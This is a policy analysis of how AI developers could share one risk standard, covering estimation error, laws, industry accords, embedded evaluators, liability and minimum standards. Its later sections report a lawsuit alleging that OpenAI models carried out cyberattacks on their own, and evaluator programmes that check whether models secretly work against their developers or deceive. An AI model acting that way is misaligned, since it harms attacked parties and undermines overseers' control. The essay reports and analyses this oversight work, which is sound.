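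The test result doesn't show how much the model would help attackers against a defended network, because nobody defended the simulated one. The first developer thinks real defenders would stop most of the attacks that worked in the simulation, so the model would raise an attack's chance of success from 10% to 12%. The second thinks it would raise the chance from 10% to 30%.

| | First developer | Second developer |
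|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get help | 50 | 50 |
| Added chance of success | 2 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 1 | 10 |
| Added harm per year | $10 million | $100 million |
| Verdict under the $30 million limit | Release | Withhold |

The developers have the same test result, safeguards and limit, but only one releases its model. A tenfold disagreement about any of the other inputs would also have led them to different decisions. Disagreements of this size are plausible because nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack, and the damage from a single attack could range from a few days of lost business to the failure of a hospital's systems.

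Errors in several inputs make the problem worse. If a developer's estimate of each of the five inputs is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent and lognormal, its estimate of the total harm is typically wrong by a factor of about 12 (3 raised to the power of √5). Suppose the true harm is $10 million, a third of the limit. Two developers making separate estimates would still disagree about 44% of the time on whether the harm exceeds the limit.

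Better evidence would make opposite verdicts less common. If each input were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5, the developers would disagree about 20% of the time. More accurate estimates bring developers closer to agreement when they share a limit, unless the true risk is very close to it, but may not reduce disagreement when their limits differ.

A regulator could also tell every developer to use the same figures for attackers, attempts and damage. Each developer would then estimate only how often its safeguards fail and how much its model helps attackers. In the example with errors of a factor of three, this would reduce the rate of opposite verdicts from 44% to about 36%. HSE does something similar when it advises on building near a chemical plant. It calculates the risk to a hypothetical person with standard characteristics, so the answer doesn't depend on who lives there.

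Standard figures would also use what each side knows. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack. But if the government's figures are wrong, every developer will make the same mistake.

A safety margin is less useful for producing agreement. If the regulator required each estimate to be less than a tenth of the limit, a developer could release only if it estimated the harm at less than $3 million. In the original example, the chance that a given developer releases would fall from about 67% to 31%. But two developers would still reach opposite decisions about 43% of the time, because their estimates would vary as much as before.

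### Are these numbers false precision?

The obvious objection to such a calculation is that it makes guesses look like measurements. A company might give a figure of $10 million when it could easily be $1 million or $100 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range of plausible values rather than a clear limit. A company that wanted to release its model could choose whichever end of that range supported release.

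The limits for nuclear power rest on better evidence. Engineers can observe how often pumps and valves fail, and combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. Even so, HSE had to allow for human errors and other things it could not measure. In 1988, it calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million a year, then concluded that the true figure was between that and 1 in 100,000. Past failure rates are also a better guide for a reactor than for an AI model, because attackers look for ways around the model's safeguards.

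But capability thresholds depend on the same guesses. In the worked example, a regulator could turn its $30 million limit into a capability threshold. If 50 attempts get help and each successful attack does $10 million in damage, the model could raise the chance of success by at most six percentage points. If the safeguards failed in 1% of attempts instead of 5%, the maximum would be 30 points. Doubling the number of attackers would halve the maximum.

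A developer that simply chose six points as its threshold would rely on all these assumptions, whether or not it wrote them down. If the number of attackers later doubled, the expected harm would double too, but the threshold would stay the same and the developer's policy would not require it to reconsider. Most developers describe their thresholds in words, which makes the assumptions even harder to find.

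The reply gives a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust the answer. If two developers publish their inputs, outsiders can see that the developers disagree about how well real networks are defended, and researchers can study that question. If they publish only their thresholds, outsiders may wrongly conclude that one developer cares less about the harm.

Developers can also honestly report the result as a range. The first developer might report that the added harm is probably between $1 million and $100 million a year. That range includes the regulator's limit, so the developer can't claim the calculation shows its model is safe enough. It would need better evidence, stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.

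A rough estimate is still useful when it is far from the limit. If the central estimate were $100,000 a year, the model would remain below the $30 million limit even if that estimate were 100 times too low. A central estimate of $5 billion would put the model over the limit even if it were 100 times too high.

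## What rules or agreements could make developers apply one standard?

A limit on risk makes developers' decisions consistent only if someone can hold every developer to it. The main laws and agreements on advanced AI don't hold developers to a common limit. Most let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, then try to hold it to the limit it chose.

The table covers two laws already in force, one that takes effect in January 2027, a proposed law, and two voluntary arrangements from autumn 2026.

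| | Who sets the acceptable level? | Who checks? | What can follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Each developer, which must justify its criteria | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model or its withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | State attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
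| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Each developer | A new state office and the attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers approved by the state | The same certifiers | Loss of the certificate and the legal protection it brings |
| White House accord | Each company | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
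| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Public criticism, subject to limits on what they can publish |

### Laws that hold developers to their own limits

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attacks, secure them and report serious incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

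Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following its Code of Practice. For each systemic risk, a signatory must write down how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its criteria. It must also leave a margin for error, and can go ahead with a model only if each risk meets those criteria.

The Code therefore requires every signatory to decide how much risk is acceptable but lets each set its own limit. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that accepts 3% could both comply, as long as each can justify its limit. The Commission might gradually create a common standard by ruling on these limits. If it rejected the 3% limit as poorly justified, every other developer would learn that 3% was too high. But the Commission would have to be willing to overrule companies that know far more about their models than it does.

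California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. All large developers have to consider harms of that size, but the law sets no limit on how likely such a harm may be.

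OpenAI could comply with both the California and EU laws without changing how it decides which risks are acceptable. In its May 2026 governance framework for both jurisdictions, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A law that enforces companies' own promises can also discourage them from making strict ones. A developer that promises to stop 99% of dangerous requests breaks its promise if it stops 98%, but one that promises "appropriate" safeguards might stop 90% and still claim to have complied.

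The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have given them a common standard, though a vague one, because courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that dropped the ban and largely follows California's approach.

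Illinois lawmakers have also taken up advanced AI, in SB 315. A state could strengthen such a law by requiring outside audits. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress want independent security audits for the most powerful models nationwide. Audits would make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but unless the law also set a limit, auditors would be holding each company to a different limit.

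SB 813, another California bill, would have moved the decision outside the company. As introduced in 2025, it let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Each certifier could apply one standard to all its customers, but if several certifiers competed, developers could choose the most lenient. To prevent this, the state would have to set a minimum standard for certifiers, and so would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

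In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that government, academics and civil society should help decide how much risk is acceptable, because the risks fall on everyone. They point out that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also cite a survey in which AI experts rated limits on intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce large-scale harm, though some experts commented that the limits might work only if legitimate third parties set them.

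### What the companies have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum could be a natural place for developers to agree on a limit, but its work on thresholds has mainly given them a common vocabulary. In 2025, the Forum left open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Newman and colleagues doubt that bodies like the Forum can provide independent oversight, because the leading developers supply nearly all the funding for these bodies.

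Anthropic has published more specific recommendations for the whole industry, but its policy separates these from what it promises to do alone. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down improving AI so that safety work could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Anthropic committed only to the first part of his plan, giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

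Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the idea, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither fully endorsed Amodei's proposals. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*.

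The White House accord, which six companies signed later that month, is broader but less demanding. Crowell & Moring describe it as a single page. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors check whether a company's controls do what the company intends, so a company that meant to block 90% of dangerous requests and one that meant to block 99% could both pass. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could still produce a common limit, but nothing obliges the signatories to adopt one.

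Amodei later proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development generally. Legal speed limits would go further than SB 53 because a company could no longer comply just by following its own framework.

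Amodei also believes that companies can raise each other's standards without an agreement. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for things recruits can see, such as published safety research. It is less likely to change how much risk a company accepts, because outsiders rarely know this.

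### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can check

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will study its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

- Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
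- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and plans a separate test of its monitoring systems.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

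These assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would detect it if they didn't. None of the four organisations will decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but they could help a future decision-maker by checking facts that only OpenAI knows now, such as how often its monitoring fails.

Transluce published the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff can see some models' raw written reasoning and many records from past training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will report what it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

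Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment from OpenAI, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. This severely limits a programme meant to reassure outsiders, because they can object to a release most effectively before it happens.

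Apollo's terms partly protect its ability to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information it learns only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, which would at least tell readers that something was missing.

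The arrangements fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than his pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms.

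OpenAI has good reasons for some of these restrictions. An outsider with full access could leak a model's weights or trade secrets, and a company should have time to repair a dangerous flaw before anyone describes it publicly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already listed time for repairs among its principles for outside assessments. But OpenAI could screen assessors for security without deciding which evidence they see. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the whole programme as useful, voluntary work but insists that it doesn't fulfil the pledge.

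Even full access at one company wouldn't show whether it was more careful than another. To compare companies, the same assessors would have to ask the same questions at each and publish comparable answers. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too, so such a comparison is possible in principle if some organisations work at both companies.

### Veto, majority or outside panel

Developers could go further and let a group decide whether each of them may release a model. The group could allow a release that is too dangerous or block one that is safe enough, and its voting rule affects which mistake is more likely.

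The five developers in the earlier model all have a limit of 1%, and their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. Whether the true risk is 2% or 0.5%, each developer has about a 16% chance of estimating it to be on the wrong side of the limit.

| Rule | True risk 2%: someone wrongly releases | True risk 0.5%: everyone wrongly holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 58% | 0.01% |
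| Any member can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Outside panel pools all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A veto removes the unilateralist's curse, because a dangerous model is released only if all five developers underestimate the danger. But one developer that overestimates the danger can stop everyone from releasing a safe model, and this becomes more likely as more members join. That might be justified for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A company can correct some mistakes after releasing a model on its own servers, so a rule that blocks more than half of safe models looks too strict in that case.

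A majority vote makes both mistakes uncommon. The panel does slightly better because it uses each developer's risk estimate. In a vote, a developer that puts the risk at 0.9% counts the same as one that puts it at 0.1%, although the second is much more confident that release is safe.

Shared errors weaken majority voting about as much as they weaken pooling. If half the variance in the developers' errors comes from a shared source, the chance of a wrong release by majority vote rises to about 11%.

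The rule also determines whose risk tolerance counts. Suppose the five developers know the exact risk but have limits of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%. If each acts alone, at least one will release any model with a risk below 3%. If any developer can veto a release, that threshold falls to 0.5%, the strictest limit, and under majority voting it is 1%. A panel would need its own limit, set by the panel or by whoever appointed it.

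Members of a voting group would also have commercial reasons to vote badly. A company whose new model was six months late could veto its rivals' models, or two companies could approve each other's. An outside panel avoids this if its members have no stake in the companies and can see each model's safeguards. But the panel would need the power to stop a release, which none of OpenAI's assessors has.

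### The antitrust problem

Joint decisions may also be illegal. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay AI models could look like that. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

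The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. They can probably share methods for testing safeguards without much difficulty, because that doesn't stop anyone from selling a product. A promise that nobody will release a model before March, or a veto over a rival's release, is much riskier. An agreement on a maximum level of risk falls in between, since it would keep some products off the market.

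Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. A law could exempt safety agreements, but officials would have to check that companies weren't using the exemption to protect their profits. A law that set the standard directly would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei saying he prefers regulation of all leading US developers for this reason.

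### Making developers pay for the damage

Governments could also narrow the differences between developers by making them pay for the harm their models cause, without telling them how much risk to accept. Each developer would then have a financial reason to count other people's losses as its own.

In the earlier model, a developer's limit is its benefit from a release divided by its loss from a catastrophe. Suppose two developers care only about money, each would gain $1 billion from a release, and the law makes them pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. One has $400 billion in assets and the other $25 billion.

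| Damage from a catastrophe | Limit if the developer paid in full | Larger developer's limit | Smaller developer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.25% | 4% |

Liability gives the two developers the same limit when both can pay for the damage. But neither can pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Damage beyond $25 billion gives the smaller developer no further financial reason to be careful, and the same is true of the larger one beyond $400 billion. Liability therefore works better for moderate harms than for the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address. The problem may be worse than the table suggests, because an AI company's assets are largely its expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before victims were paid.

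Liability also doesn't change the gains a developer expects from a release, so developers that expected different gains would still have different limits on acceptable risk, even if they could each pay for all the harm they caused.

Courts have only begun to consider what AI developers owe the public. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its models carried out on their own, including the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged risks, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer has found.

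The suit makes two kinds of claim, which would affect the industry differently. The first, under consumer protection law, is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. If that claim succeeds, other companies will learn to keep their promises or to promise less. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public. To decide that claim, a court might have to say how much care is enough, regardless of what the company had promised, and its answer could become a common standard. Such a ruling would probably take years, and courts in other states could disagree with it.

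Lawsuits over misuse face another obstacle. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is most obviously at fault. To win a case against the developer, the hospital would have to show that the developer was careless, that better safeguards would have stopped the attack, and that the attacker couldn't have managed it with another model. The last requirement is the marginal-risk argument again, so a developer's liability could weaken as other companies release similar models.

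Compulsory insurance would help with harms that one company can't afford. Suppose every developer had to insure itself for $10 billion. An insurer that put the chance of a full claim at 0.5% a year would need a premium of at least $50 million, or at least $200 million if it put the chance at 2%. A developer with weak safeguards would then pay a higher premium every year, even if nothing went wrong. An insurer that covered several developers would also have a reason to assess them all in the same way.

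However, insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base premiums on. When insurers compete, the one that underestimates the risk most will offer the lowest price and win the business. One flaw could also cause losses for thousands of companies at once, which makes insurers reluctant to offer much cover.

The nuclear industry has the same difficulty with very large accidents. In the United States, plant operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds their coverage, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, and that incentive could be useful among AI developers. But the law caps what operators pay, so the public bears much of the risk of the worst accidents.

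### The case against one standard

A common standard that is too low could make matters worse. Companies are most likely to agree on a rule that none finds burdensome, so a voluntary standard will tend to resemble what the least careful company already does. A stricter company might then relax its safeguards, since it could tell customers and courts that it met the industry's standard.

Companies that help write a rule may shape it to suit themselves. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies "form a safety cartel". He accepts that many of their concerns are genuine. But OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper open-weight rivals, and rules that those rivals struggled to meet would protect the two companies' profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly points out that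 Amodei called for a slower race when his company, Anthropic, was winning it.

Commercial interest doesn't show that a proposed rule is wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the largest companies set the details. Rules can also burden small companies more. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. California and New York reduce this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exemption is risky because a small company could release a dangerous model.

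Choosing neutral people to apply a standard is also difficult. The American Conservative objects that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR's connection to Anthropic is indirect, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture's contract is a more obvious concern, since an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one customer has a strong reason to keep that customer happy.

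A standard could also ignore differences in how well companies' safeguards work. If it banned the public release of any model above a certain level of hacking ability, it would treat a developer whose safeguards stopped 99.9% of attackers the same as one whose safeguards stopped half of them. Neither would have much reason to improve its safeguards. A standard based on the risk that remains after safeguards would be fairer, but much harder to check.

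Finally, a panel's mistake could become every developer's mistake. When the five developers in the earlier example decide separately about a model with a 2% risk, the chance that all five wrongly release it is about 0.01%. When a panel decides, they all release or all hold back, so that chance rises to 1.3%. The panel is still better overall, because it reduces the average number of wrong releases from about 0.8 to 0.06.

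That advantage comes entirely from the panel's better estimate. If the panel were only as accurate as one developer, all five developers would wrongly release together 16% of the time. The average number of wrong releases would be the same as if each had decided alone, but they would happen all at once, leaving no cautious company to show that a safer choice was possible. People who support a single reviewer therefore need to show that it would be more accurate than the companies, as well as more independent.

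### A minimum that developers can exceed

Many of these objections are weaker if the common standard is only a minimum. Suppose the five developers have limits of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%, and a law forbids any release with a risk above 1%. The two developers with the highest limits must lower them to 1%, and the strictest can keep its limit of 0.5%. The developers will still disagree about a model with a risk of 0.8%, but if the law works as intended, none of them will release one with a risk of 2%.

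A law that set only a minimum standard would address the most important disagreement, because the developer with the loosest limit can expose everyone to harm. A developer that is stricter than necessary mostly loses its own customers and revenue, though the public also loses any good its model would have done. Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos Preview under such a law. If the minimum turned out to be too low, some companies might still be more careful than the law required, but a law that also set a maximum would prevent this.

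Competition would push stricter companies towards the minimum, so the level of that minimum matters. A 3% minimum would change nothing in this example and might give the other companies an excuse to relax. Legislators would also have to revise it as models changed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei's proposals for legislation as a minimum in this sense, and says Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would override the states. A weak national rule would be much harder to correct if Congress also barred states from going further.

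A legal limit of 1% would also be difficult to enforce as long as risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. The first version of the rule could instead require steps that an inspector can check. For example, it could require independent testers to attack the final safeguards for a fixed number of hours before a public release, and require the developer to fix any universal jailbreak they find and let them test again. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to wait for AISI to confirm its repairs before releasing GPT-5.5.

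Such a test would require two developers to meet the same condition, and outsiders could see whether they had. Passing it wouldn't prove that a model's risk was below 1%. The rule would need separate terms for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards, and it would have little effect on developers abroad unless their governments adopted a similar rule.
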